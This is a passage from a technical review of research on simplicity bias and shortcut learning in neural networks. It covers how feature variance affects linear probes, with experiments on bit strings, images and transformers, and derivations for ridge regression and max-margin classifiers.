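In ordinary convolutional networks, colour explained the most variance at the final pooling layer, which combines information from across the picture. This matches the result for bit strings. In an 18-layer ResNet, which has residual connections that add the input of a group of layers to its output, colour led briefly at the start of training, but shape then overtook it and explained the most. In both kinds of network, the differences were weaker in the last layer before the outputs.

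One proposed explanation is that residual connections favour features that, like shape, require information from a large area. But adding residual connections to the bit-string networks didn't change the balance between easy and hard features, so this can't be the full explanation.

The preference for shape also depended on what else was in the picture. In a second set of images, each with three objects, the networks had to report one object's colour, texture and shape, and whether the other two matched in each respect. Here the ResNets, like the ordinary networks, represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. Both kinds of network represented the single object's properties more strongly than the matches, which are harder to compute.

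The new task differed from the old one in several ways, and Lampinen and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences. They first returned to single objects but used two-way labels instead of ten-way ones. Shape still led, but by less. They then added two other objects that were not needed to predict the label, and colour and texture moved ahead of shape. Most of the reversal therefore seems to come from the extra objects, but it is unclear why they have this effect.

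The same paper also tests transformers in which an encoder reads a sequence and a decoder reports its features one after another. On strings of letters, simpler features explained more variance just before the output, as they did with bit strings. Features that the model had to report earlier also explained more variance there. In the encoder, features involving more letters tended to explain more variance.

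With strings of nested brackets, whether the easy or the hard feature explains more variance can depend on the layer. The type of the first bracket, which can be identified without tracking the nesting, explained the most variance just before the output, while the maximum nesting depth explained the most in the encoder. In simple English sentences, properties with many possible values, such as which noun played a given role, explained more variance near the output than two-way properties such as singular or plural. The layer used for a probe could therefore affect which feature has the advantage, even within one network.

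### Low variance and importance

"Bias" may be the wrong word for these differences if it means an error in the network. The features require different computations, and Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 follow-up that the differences in variance reflect this. They keep the word mainly because the differences can mislead people who draw conclusions from representations. Many methods treat variance as a sign of importance, so a researcher who used them on the bit-string network would conclude that it computes A and little else.

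The same problem affects comparisons between networks. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature have representations most like those of networks that use only the easy one. In the later experiments, two networks that both compute parities could even look less similar to each other than each did to a network that computes only linear features. A researcher comparing a network with a brain could therefore find a close match that is due entirely to the simple features they share.

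Giving every direction equal weight, regardless of its variance, wouldn't solve this. The bit-string network has two outputs, and each depends on a single direction in the last hidden layer. Variation in the other 62 dimensions has no effect on its answers, so equal weighting would mostly reflect directions that the network doesn't use. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that studying representations still gives some understanding, since the strongly represented features do affect behaviour, but that a complete account is harder to reach without knowing in advance which features to look for.

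They also describe an extreme case from cryptography, homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. A system built this way can use information that no simple classifier could find in its internal states. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and trained networks don't seem to work like this.

### Classifiers trained on the frozen representations

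In the final experiment, Lampinen and colleagues fitted new classifiers to the representations of several of the trained bit-string networks. Some were linear probes, and others had one or two hidden layers of 128 units. The new label agreed with the easy feature and with the hard feature independently, each with probability p. They varied p from 0.5 to 1 and tested each classifier on data in which the features were decorrelated and only one of them predicted the label.

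At low values of p, the classifiers relied on both features equally. As p rose, they relied more on the easy one, and they strongly preferred it when both features were highly predictive. They neglected the parity even though the networks had learned to compute it without error and it predicted the new label exactly as well as A did.

In earlier work, people trained whole networks on a label that two features predict. Such a network may favour the easy feature because it never learns to compute the hard one. In these experiments, both features were available from the start, so the preference must have arisen while the classifiers were learning from the representation.

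The equal reliance at p = 0.5 is not very informative, because neither feature predicts the label there and a classifier has no reason to use either. The comparison between moderate and high values of p is more interesting. The features disagree on 42% of the training samples at p = 0.7, but on only 2% at p = 0.99. At any p below 1, the label matches each feature on half of these conflict samples, apart from chance variation, so they never favour the easy feature.

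The optimal classifier would treat the features alike at every p below 1. With e and h written as ±1, the logarithm of the odds that the label is +1 is

log(p/(1 − p)) · (e + h).

Both weights grow with p but remain equal, so any preference for the easy feature counts as shortcut bias. A linear probe could come close to these weights if sums of activations gave the values of both features cleanly. Logistic regression would then find them, given unlimited data and no weight penalty.

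So the preference at p below 1 must come from something that falls short of this ideal. There may have been too few samples or a penalty on the weights, or training may have stopped before the weight on the parity finished growing. The sum that gives the parity may also vary more from string to string, which would make the parity a noisier signal for the probe even though its sign is always right. The classifiers' training settings would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper's table of settings covers only the networks. The paper doesn't report the classifiers' optimiser, number of samples, length of training or weight penalty. These settings matter even more at p = 1, because many different weightings fit the labels perfectly.

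There are other reasons to treat the result as a demonstration rather than a measurement. The figure pools linear and nonlinear classifiers because their results were reportedly similar, so it doesn't show the size of the effect for linear probes alone. The text describes the preference as strong but gives no number. The experiment used only small bit-string networks that had learned to output exactly the two features that later both predicted the label. Developers don't normally train a language model to output the features that people later probe for, and the model may represent them in a less orderly way.

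Lampinen and colleagues attribute the result to how strongly the network represents each feature. They suggest that the same thing could happen inside a network during ordinary training. Later layers learn from the output of earlier ones, so a feature that the early layers represent strongly would have an advantage in the later layers. Uneven representations would then partly cause simplicity bias. But the experiment doesn't isolate the role of variance, because the feature with more variance was always also simpler and learned first.

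### A small replication and a missing test

Bakhtiari (2024) repeated a simplified version of the experiment in an online post. When both features predicted the label with high probability, the classifier again relied heavily on the easy one. This is modest support, since the simulation was small and Lampinen commented on a draft of the post.

Bakhtiari then tested the same classifier on samples in which both features predicted the label only weakly. Its answers shifted towards the class associated with the absence of the easy feature. Experiments with people inspired this test. In a motion-processing area of the monkey brain, more neurons prefer expanding patterns, like those seen when moving forward, than contracting ones. Yet people who watched noisy versions of these patterns tended to report contraction. Bakhtiari's explanation is that people rely mainly on the neurons for expansion,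 and when a weak signal makes those neurons respond less, people take this to mean that there is no expansion.

The parallel with the classifier is inexact. A classifier that copies a balanced bit gives each answer half the time, however weakly that bit predicts the label. A shift towards "absent" needs another cause, such as noise that makes the easy feature harder to detect or a smaller share of samples that contain it. The post only briefly describes how Bakhtiari generated the weak-signal samples, so it's hard to tell what caused the shift.

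Neither experiment shows whether probes rely on the simpler feature or the one that explains more variance, but existing networks could be used to test this. In the ResNets trained on single objects, colour is easier and learned first, but shape explains more variance. If a probe trained on a label that both features predict relied on shape, that would be good evidence that variance matters more than simplicity. The bit-string networks in which dropout reversed the gap in variance would allow the same comparison, as would networks that learned the parity first, where the gap is smaller. Lampinen and colleagues report the variance explained for all of these networks but do not report this comparison for classifiers trained on them.

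## Controlled experiments: networks trained on one label that both features predict

Lampinen and colleagues trained their networks with a separate output for each feature, so the networks had to learn both. Most networks that people probe had no such requirement. Several features may have helped to predict the same target during training, and a network could remove most of its errors using only the easy ones. The network may therefore represent the hard feature only partly, or not at all, by the time someone fits a probe to it.

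### Absent, weak and strong features

Researchers can check how strongly a layer represents the hard feature by training a linear probe to decode it on samples in which the easy feature is uninformative. If the probe does no better than chance, the feature is absent, and no linear probe on that layer can use it, whatever the training data. The feature is weak if the probe beats chance but makes many errors, or if the probe decodes it accurately but it explains much less variance than the easy feature. A probe trained on the label can use a weak feature but tends not to when an easy feature predicts the same label. A strong feature can be decoded accurately and explains about as much variance as the easy one.

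Suppose a representation has two activations, 10e and ch + z, where e is the easy feature, h is the hard feature, and z is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If c = 0, h is absent. If c = 10, h is strong. If c = 1, h is weak because it explains only about 1% of the variance, though a linear classifier still reads it correctly 98% of the time. If c = 0.1, h is weak because no probe can read it correctly more than 58% of the time, so even ideal training data would help little.

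Parity was weak by this definition in the networks of Lampinen and colleagues, because it was perfectly decodable but explained little of the variance. A feature can be absent from one layer and strong in another. A nonlinear probe may also recover a feature that is absent for a linear probe, such as parity in the raw bit string.

### What image networks keep

Hermann and Lampinen measured how well features could be decoded from networks before and after training on a label that two features predict. Each picture showed a single object, and the objects varied in shape, texture and colour, as in the later experiments of Lampinen and colleagues. Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and ResNet-50 to classify the objects. They then froze the networks and trained linear decoders for all three features on pictures in which the features were uncorrelated.

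In an untrained AlexNet, the decoders identified colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer. On a second set of pictures, in which many copies of a small letter formed a large one, they identified each letter more than 60% of the time from the same layer, with chance at 4.3%. When only one feature predicted the label, training made that feature easier to decode and the others harder, though still decodable above chance.

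Hermann and Lampinen then made two features match perfectly, so that, for example, every triangle was red and either feature was enough to predict the label. In both kinds of network, one of the two always ended up much easier to decode than the other. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture, which is the same order as in untrained networks. In some layers, training made the harder feature even harder to decode than before, although it predicted the label perfectly. In AlexNet, this happened to shape when it was paired with colour, and to texture when it was paired with shape.

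In a further experiment, one feature always predicted the label and a second matched the label with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Hermann and Lampinen expected the second feature to become more decodable as this probability rose, but the loss of decodability stayed roughly constant until the probability reached 0.9, where the feature became slightly easier to decode than in an untrained network. A feature's correlation with the training label therefore poorly predicts how well a later probe can decode it.

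### Ease against predictivity in bit strings

In the image experiments, the networks lost no accuracy by using the easier feature. In Hermann and Lampinen's bit-string experiments, using it could reduce accuracy, because the easy feature's predictivity varied while the hard feature's stayed at 0.9. One half of each 32-bit string contained the easy feature, a single bit, and the other half contained the hard feature, the parity (XOR) of two bits. The networks had four hidden layers and trained on 256 strings.

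Since the two features err independently, the best possible classifier follows the more predictive one whenever they disagree. When the easy feature's predictivity is 0.8, that classifier would always follow the parity and be right 90% of the time, but the trained networks already relied more on the easy feature. They had enough capacity and data to learn the parity, because they relied on it when the easy feature had low predictivity.

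Decoders trained on the last hidden layer recovered the easy feature fairly accurately even when it had no relation to the label, but they recovered the parity reliably only when the network was using it. To check whether the parity was still present in a form that a linear decoder can't recover, Hermann and Lampinen tried decoders with a hidden layer and eight times as many examples as the networks had trained on. These did only slightly better. The parity was close to absent in the networks that weren't using it, so a new probe couldn't have recovered it.

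A decoder could still recover a single input bit about 80% of the time, even when the bit came from the half of the string whose feature was unpredictive. If both bits of the parity could be recovered at that rate, with independent errors, combining them would give the correct parity 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), which is better than chance but too low for a good classifier.

In one set of runs, the easy feature had a predictivity of only 0.65. Before training, decoders read it correctly about 75% of the time and could not read the parity. The networks learned the easy feature first, and both its decodability and its use rose sharply. As they learned the parity, their reliance on the easy feature declined but stayed above chance. By the end, decoders still read the parity correctly less than 80% of the time, and the networks' answers on the test for that feature matched it at a rate also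 below 80%. Following the parity perfectly would have scored 90%. Learning the easy feature first may have caused some of the shortfall, but so may the small training set, in which about 26 of the 256 labels contradicted the parity.

### Outputs that do not depend on the hard feature at all

At about the same time, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) reported a more extreme result in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They call a feature simpler if its decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces. Their simplest feature is a coordinate that is positive for one class and negative for the other. Their complex features are coordinates along which the two classes alternate in five or seven bands. Each feature alone is enough to predict the label.

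Shah and colleagues measured reliance by shuffling a feature's values among the test samples. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex coordinates at once changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a wide network given one simple feature and 249 complex ones. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate from the data, the same networks learned the bands and reached 100% accuracy.

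The networks also relied on the simple coordinate when it was the worse predictor. Shah and colleagues added noise to it so that it could predict at most 95% of labels, while every seven-band coordinate still predicted all of them. The best networks from a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay still reached only 94–95% test accuracy. For a simplified dataset and a network with one hidden layer, Shah and colleagues proved that training leaves the weights on a three-band coordinate near their small random starting values, while the weights on the simple one grow by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined simplicity bias more generally for such networks and rigorously established it.

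The image version stacks a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, pairing zeros with cars in one class and ones with trucks in the other. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, used only the digit. GoogLeNet, one of the four, distinguished the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

These tests all measure a network's output, so they provide little evidence about whether a probe could still find the vehicle in the hidden layers. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes a small network that compresses and reconstructs its inputs, in which one output no longer reflected its feature. Restoring a single constant in the output layer partly recovered the feature, because its signal was still present but below the output's threshold.

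In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained small fully connected networks on the digit-and-vehicle images and found the same complete reliance on the digit, even with Muon, a newer optimiser that gives relatively more weight to less prominent features. Yunis then retrained the networks repeatedly, each time blocking the weight directions that had been most important in earlier rounds. After enough rounds, the networks began to use the vehicles. A linear probe on the middle layers distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy for five networks from early rounds and 69.3% for five from late rounds.

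Judging by the 65.1% figure, the vehicle is weakly present in the early networks. But training may have contributed nothing to this figure, since there is no figure for untrained networks to compare it with, and Hermann and Lampinen found that a layer with random weights also passes on much of the information in the pixels. The gain in the late rounds is also uncertain, because it is about as large as the reported spread of the late figure (3.9 percentage points).

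### When availability outweighs predictivity

A parity differs from a single bit in computation, learning order and variance all at once. Hermann and colleagues built a training-data generator that can vary only the size of a feature. It multiplies each of the two bell-curve features described earlier by its amplification, places them along random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and adds them. Both features are then linear in the input, so a classifier could cancel the difference in amplification through its choice of weights.

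When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks with eight layers of rectified units relied more on the amplified feature than on the other. They still showed a shortcut bias when the amplified feature's predictivity was 0.85 and its amplification was 64 times that of the other feature. This bias grew with the number of layers. A single hidden layer of rectified or tanh units was enough to produce the bias, whereas linear models were relatively unbiased.

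When Hermann and colleagues instead varied nesting (the extra nonlinear layers) and kept amplification equal, networks favoured the less deeply nested feature. So a difference in either size or computational difficulty is enough to produce a preference, at least when the whole network is trained.

Hermann and colleagues support this with a calculation for very wide networks with one hidden layer. If a is a feature's amplification and μ is again the distance of its class averages from the midpoint, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. For predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85, μ is 1.28 and 1.04, so the network should be more sensitive to the weaker predictor once that feature's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The calculation gives little indication of how large the difference in sensitivity is. It uses an approximate formula for the rectifier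 and assumes that samples lie close to their class averages. The two features' effects differ only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure.

Size has a similar effect in images. In one experiment, the colour of a circle and the colour of a square each predicted the class. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle when the circle covered more pixels than the square. When the circle had four times the square's area, the network relied too much on it even when it was less predictive than the square.

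The same group then used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with the type of bird as the label. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on pictures where the background matched the bird and dropped sharply on pictures where it didn't. The best possible classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. Photographs of celebrities gave a similar result, with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the other feature.

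A weakness of that comparison is that the ideal classifier identifies the bird perfectly, while a network trained from scratch on about 1,200 pictures doesn't. If the network recognises the type of bird 80% of the time, its prediction of the type agrees with the label on only about 79% of pictures, so a background with a predictivity of 0.9 is the better clue. Hermann and colleagues would reasonably count this under availability, but it differs from neglecting a bird that the network can recognise.

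They also edited the pictures, and accuracy on incongruent ones rose when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour. They repeated these tests on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, freezing it and training only a new output layer, which amounts to a linear probe. Pretraining helped, but a clear and detailed background still made the classifier rely less on the bird. Because the network was frozen, the edits could affect the probe only through the representation it received.

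Availability is harder to measure outside such a generator. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures it from a network's behaviour during training and finds that a shortcut's availability rises with its correlation with the label, so the measure is not independent of predictivity. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares fully connected networks with transformers and avoids this dependence by using the number of bits in a parity as the measure.

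### How an easy feature slows the learning of a hard one

If the training data contain conflict samples, learning the hard feature can still improve the network's predictions. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) examined whether networks eventually learn it, using pairs of functions on strings of bits. The core feature always equals the label, and the spurious feature agrees with the label with probability λ. In one pair, the spurious feature is the parity of four bits and the core feature is the parity of ten. The networks had one hidden layer of 100 units and saw fresh samples at every step. Qiu and colleagues measured how much the network relied on each feature and how well a new last layer, trained on balanced data, could decode it.

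The simpler parity has a large head start. With n input bits, each additional bit in a parity reduces its initial effect on the weights by a factor of roughly √n. Once the network has learned the spurious feature, it also learns the core feature more slowly, and the reason is visible in the logistic loss. A sample affects the weights in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. A network that has learned only the spurious feature, and is as confident as the data justify, gives the wrong label a probability of 1 − λ on agreeing samples and λ on conflict samples. The average effect is

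λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ),

compared with 1/2 for a network that has learned nothing. The push towards the core feature is therefore 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would have been. This is 36% at λ = 0.9 and 4% at λ = 0.99, and it goes to zero as λ approaches 1. The general effect, in which learning one predictive feature inhibits learning another, has the name gradient starvation, which *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) uses in its review of work on competing features.

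The experimental results are consistent with this. Simpler spurious features and higher values of λ both made the networks learn the core feature later, and the delay increased suddenly beyond a certain λ. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one caused a delay. But the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even with λ as high as 0.99.

That seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, whose networks never used the seven-band coordinates, which predict the label perfectly, even though the simple coordinate failed on 5% of samples. Much of the difference is probably due to their fixed training set. Their networks reached 98–99.9% accuracy on that set but only about 95% on new data, so they had largely memorised the exceptions, and a memorised exception no longer pushes the network towards a better rule. A network trained on fresh samples at every step has no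 fixed set of exceptions to memorise. Qiu and colleagues also found that slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse results when data were limited.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, have since proved part of this picture. Their label is the XOR of two bits, and a third bit agrees with it on all but a few samples, called conflict samples. A network with one hidden layer learns the third bit first and exponentially fast. After as much training as it would need to learn the XOR if the third bit were uninformative, its accuracy is close to 100% on agreeing samples and close to zero on conflict samples. The proof requires the share of conflict samples to shrink as the inputs get longer. For a constant share, they have preliminary evidence that the network learns the XOR later in training, as Qiu and colleagues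 had found for parities. A hard feature may therefore be absent at one point in training and decodable later, so the length of training matters when choosing a network to probe.

Learning the core feature doesn't remove the spurious one. Qiu and colleagues could still decode the spurious feature late in training when λ was high, and it faded only when λ was around 0.6. This fits the runs of Hermann and Lampinen in which an easy feature with a predictivity of 0.65 weakened. To explain why the spurious feature persists, Qiu and colleagues write the network's score as γ_c times the core feature plus γ_s times the spurious one, with both features equal to ±1. They state that the best γ_s goes to zero as γ_c grows without limit. Setting the derivative of their loss to zero shows that it instead approaches half of log(λ/(1 − λ)), which, if anything, strengthens their conclusion that the spurious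 feature persists. At λ = 0.9, the best γ_s falls from 2.2 before the network has learned the core feature to about 1.1 afterwards.

A probe on such a network receives both features, and how easily it can separate them depends on which units encode them. Qiu and colleagues found that individual hidden units specialised, with some having large weights on the spurious bits and others on the core bits. In image networks, they retrained the last layer once for each feature and found that few units had large weights both times. This would explain why retraining the last layer on balanced data works, since it can reduce the weights on the spurious units without changing the others. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports the same separation for coloured digits. Of 32 units in the last hidden layer, the retrained classifiers used three for the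 digit and one for the colour. However, the retraining used a penalty that favours using as few units as possible, which can make the separation look cleaner than it is. If several units carry both features, the classifier may use one of them and set the weights on the rest to zero.

Lampinen and colleagues found something close to the opposite in their deeper networks, where most of the units that encoded the parity responded even more strongly to the easy feature. The training task may account for the difference, because their networks had a separate output for each feature and Qiu's had a single label. The measurements may also account for it, because Qiu and colleagues looked at weights and Lampinen and colleagues looked at the variance of activations. Measuring the activations of Qiu's networks in the same way would help explain the difference.

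## Theory: when a linear fit favours the easier feature

A linear probe can compensate for a weakly represented feature by giving it a larger weight. The unequal variances in the networks of Lampinen and colleagues therefore don't alone explain why classifiers trained on those networks neglected the parity. Something must also discourage large weights or make them slow to reach. A weight penalty or limited training time has this effect, and so does unpenalised logistic regression when a linear classifier can fit the training labels perfectly.

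### Two activations and a weight penalty

Suppose a representation has two activations, x = (3e, h), where the easy feature e and the hard feature h are each +1 or −1. The easy feature's activation has nine times the variance of the hard feature's, close to the tenfold difference in the bit-string networks. Each feature agrees with the label y with probability p, and their errors are independent. Each feature's correlation with the label is then r = 2p − 1, and the correlation between e and h is r².

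Ridge regression, which minimises the average of (y − w·x)² plus a penalty τ‖w‖², is easier to solve by hand than logistic regression. Write the score as cₑe + cₕh, so that cₑ and cₕ are the contributions of the two features. The easy feature needs a weight of only cₑ/3 to contribute cₑ, so the penalty is τ(cₑ²/9 + cₕ²). With unlimited data, the quantity to minimise is

1 + cₑ² + cₕ² + 2r²cₑcₕ − 2r(cₑ + cₕ) + τ(cₑ²/9 + cₕ²).

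Setting the derivatives with respect to cₑ and cₕ to zero gives

cₑ(1 + τ/9) + r²cₕ = r,

r²cₑ + cₕ(1 + τ) = r.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

cₑ/cₕ = (1 + τ − r²) / (1 + τ/9 − r²).

For a penalty of 1, this is (2 − r²)/(1 + 1/9 − r²).

| Predictivity p | Share of conflict samples | Ratio cₑ/cₕ, penalty 1 | Ratio, penalty 0.1 | Ratio, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 48% | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1 |
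| 0.9 | 18% | 2.9 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 6.9 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 0% | 9 | 9 | not determined |

Without a penalty, the difference in size has no effect when p is below 1. When p = 1, every pair of contributions that adds up to 1 fits the labels perfectly, so the unpenalised regression has no unique solution. Any penalty, however small, then makes the ratio 9.

The ratio rises with p because conflict samples become rarer. These samples favour neither feature, so a gap between the contributions adds (cₑ − cₕ)² to the squared error. This term pushes the contributions together, while the penalty pushes them apart because the easy feature needs less weight for the same contribution. With fewer conflict samples, the penalty has more influence.

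The degree of reliance depends on more than the ratio. With only these two activations, the sign of the score follows e on every conflict sample once cₑ is even slightly larger than cₕ. In a real representation, other activations also add variation to the score, which makes the change gradual. If this variation were normally distributed with a standard deviation of (cₑ + cₕ)/2, a probe with a penalty of 1 would follow the easy feature on 72% of conflict samples at p = 0.6, 83% at p = 0.9 and 95% at p = 1. This rise resembles the one Lampinen and colleagues observed, although the penalty they used, if any, is unknown.

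Stopping training early has a similar effect, even without a penalty. Gradient descent from zero takes its first step in the direction of the average of yx, which is (3r, r), so the contributions start at a ratio of 9 to 1 for any p. Later steps even them out, but this takes about 14 times as long at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.6, and it never happens at p = 1. A probe trained for a fixed number of steps would therefore prefer the easy feature more strongly as p rises.

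If the network represented the features as (e, 3h) instead, the same calculation would favour the parity by the same ratios.

### Separable data and the largest margin

Training data are linearly separable if some linear classifier classifies every sample correctly. This is common when a representation has more activations than there are training samples. On separable data, unpenalised logistic regression has no best solution, because doubling the weights of a separating classifier always lowers the loss. As the weights w grow, the loss comes to depend almost entirely on the samples with the smallest margins, where a sample's margin is y(w·x), its score multiplied by its label. Among large weight vectors of the same length, the loss is therefore lowest for the one whose smallest margin is largest.

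That is the direction of the max-margin classifier, which minimises ‖w‖² subject to y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every sample. Holstege and colleagues build on two known results. Gradient descent on the unpenalised logistic loss converges to this direction if the data are separable, and so does the penalised solution as the penalty shrinks to zero.

In the example with p = 1, the only constraint is 3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1. A probe that uses only e needs a squared length of 1/9 to satisfy it, while one that uses only h needs 1. The shortest solution is (0.3, 0.1), with a squared length of 0.1. In this solution, e contributes 0.9 and h contributes 0.1, again a ratio of 9.

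Holstege and colleagues generalise this to any representation. Centre the activations and let u₁, u₂, … be the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix, which are perpendicular directions along which the data vary independently of one another, in the sense of having zero correlation. Let λₖ be the variance along uₖ. Dividing the activations' component along each direction by its standard deviation gives the whitened coordinates

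zₖ = (uₖ·x)/√λₖ,

which all have variance 1. If vₖ = √λₖ(uₖ·w), the score w·x equals the sum of vₖzₖ, so vₖ is the change in the score for a move of one standard deviation along direction k. The squared length of the weights becomes

‖w‖² = Σ vₖ²/λₖ.

The max-margin classifier minimises this sum. Changing the score by the same amount per standard deviation adds nine times as much to it along a direction with variance 1 as along one with variance 9. Logistic regression with a fixed penalty τ minimises the logistic loss plus τ times the same sum, so the preference for high-variance directions doesn't require separable data. Holstege and colleagues propose whitening the representation before fitting because it makes every λₖ equal to 1, which removes this preference.

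However, the variances in this formula belong to directions, and a direction can mix several features. If e and h agree on every training sample, the activations (3e, h) vary only along the direction (3, 1). Whitening then leaves just one coordinate, and the max-margin classifier on it is still (0.3, 0.1) in the original activations. Whitening can change the balance between two features only if some variation in the training data distinguishes them. Conflict samples provide such variation, and differences across samples in how strongly each feature registers can too.

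### When the core feature is always right

In many image datasets, the object determines the label, but the background is sometimes misleading. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why a linear classifier would still use the background. In their tasks, a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly using only the core feature (the object). The spurious feature (the background) is a single coordinate equal to B or −B, and it is independent of the core feature given the label.

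In the simplest such task, the core feature equals the label, so the data consist of four points. Agreeing samples require w_c + Bw_s ≥ 1, and conflict samples require w_c − Bw_s ≥ 1. Adding the two constraints gives w_c ≥ 1, so the shortest weight vector that satisfies both is w_c = 1, w_s = 0. The max-margin classifier therefore does not use the spurious feature, no matter how large B makes its variance or how rare conflict samples are, as long as each label has at least one conflict sample.

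In real data, unlike these four points, the core feature varies between samples, so some lie closer to the boundary than others. Suppose the nearest agreeing samples have a core value of 1 in the direction of their label and the nearest conflict samples have a core value of 3. With B = 1, the constraints are w_c + w_s ≥ 1 and 3w_c − w_s ≥ 1. The shortest solution is now (0.5, 0.5), with a squared length of 0.5, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses only the core feature. A new conflict sample with a core value of 1 would get a score of zero.

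Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew and give a reason to expect it. For handwritten digits passed through a random layer, the weight vector needed to separate the classes grew longer as the number of training images increased. They suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult images. Because conflict samples are few, a classifier can separate them using the core feature with a much shorter weight vector than the full dataset would require, and then use the spurious feature for the remaining samples.

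Their theorem puts bounds on the result. Let g be the length of the core weights needed for the conflict samples alone, divided by the length needed for all samples. With B = 1, the max-margin classifier's weight on the spurious feature satisfies

1 − 2√g ≤ w_s ≤ 1/g − 1.

The weight is at least 0.6 at g = 0.04 and at most 0.25 at g = 0.8. The lower bound is uninformative once g reaches 1/4, so the theorem guarantees reliance only if the skew is large. In an experiment with the digits and an added two-valued "background colour", as the training correlation rose, the max-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily on images where that correlation was reversed.

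Gradient descent can also leave weight on the spurious feature when the geometry doesn't favour it. The four-point task shows how. With B = 1 and the exponential loss e^(−y(w·x)), which behaves much like the logistic loss on well-classified samples, the spurious weight rises towards

½ log(p/(1 − p)),

where the opposing pushes from agreeing and conflict samples balance. It then stays there. The core weight keeps growing, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the training time. At p = 0.9, the spurious weight levels off at 1.1, and it takes about 100,000 units of training time (steps multiplied by the learning rate) for the core weight to become ten times as large. At p = 0.99, it takes about 48 billion. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a more general version of this result and call the cause a statistical skew.

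The spurious weight does less harm than these times suggest. With B = 1, the core weight is larger than the spurious weight throughout training, so the classifier gets every conflict sample right. It makes errors only if the core signal is weaker or the spurious signal is larger than in training.

To test for a statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one with the spurious feature matching the label and one with it opposing the label. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the opposing copies ten to one. Duplicates add no new constraints, so they can't change the max-margin classifier. Networks trained on the duplicated data were still more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature's size and correlation. The statistical skew can therefore matter outside linear models, although it is hard to separate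 from the geometric skew in ordinary data.

### Memorising the exceptions

If a representation has enough activations, a probe can fit a conflict sample through details unique to that sample. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied the consequences in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. Overparameterization means making a model larger than it needs to be to fit every training sample.

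One of their experiments was close to ordinary probing. They froze a ResNet-18, passed its representations of Waterbirds images through a random layer of rectified units, and trained an unpenalised logistic regression on the result, giving the four groups equal total weight. With 90 random units, the classifier still made errors on the training images, and its worst-group test error was 26.6%. Classifiers with enough units to fit every training image had a lower average error, but their worst-group error was at least 42.4%.

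To help identify why overparameterization raised worst-group error, Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 samples in which the spurious attribute matched the label 90% of the time and the core features were much noisier than the spurious ones. The best small classifier had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of the largest ones levelled off at around 55%. Overparameterization no longer did harm when the researchers removed the information from the spurious features or made the groups equal in size.

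The explanation rests on how many samples a classifier has to memorise. Suppose there are 1,000 training samples, the spurious feature fails on 5% of them, and noise makes the core feature point the wrong way on 16%. A classifier then has to memorise 50 samples if it uses the spurious feature and 160 if it uses the core feature. Each memorised sample takes roughly the same amount of weight, so the max-margin classifier tends to favour the spurious feature, which has fewer exceptions.

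Sagawa and colleagues prove this for a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. The squared length of the weights grows with the number of conflict samples if the classifier uses the spurious feature, but with the total number of samples if it uses only the core feature. The theorem assumes that the spurious feature agrees with the label in at least 2,000 of every 2,001 samples, and it shows that the max-margin classifier's worst-group error is then at least 2/3. Without the noise features, a classifier trained on equally weighted groups has a worst-group error below 1/4. The theorem's conditions are extreme, but the simulations show the same pattern with 10% conflict samples.

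The theory also predicts which kinds of rebalancing will work. Once the data are separable, giving conflict samples more weight in the loss does not change the classifier's final direction, because the weighted and unweighted losses lead to the same max-margin classifier. Discarding agreeing samples does change it, because a classifier that uses the core feature then has fewer of them to memorise. On a hair-colour task with celebrity photographs, a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Reweighting the full dataset achieved 25.6% at best, with a small network.

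In these experiments, the core feature is noisy, so the classifier has to memorise less if it uses the spurious feature. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a similar effect can occur when the core feature h always equals the label. Each input consists of h, a shortcut Be, and d − 2 coordinates of random noise. The factor B makes the shortcut larger than the core feature.

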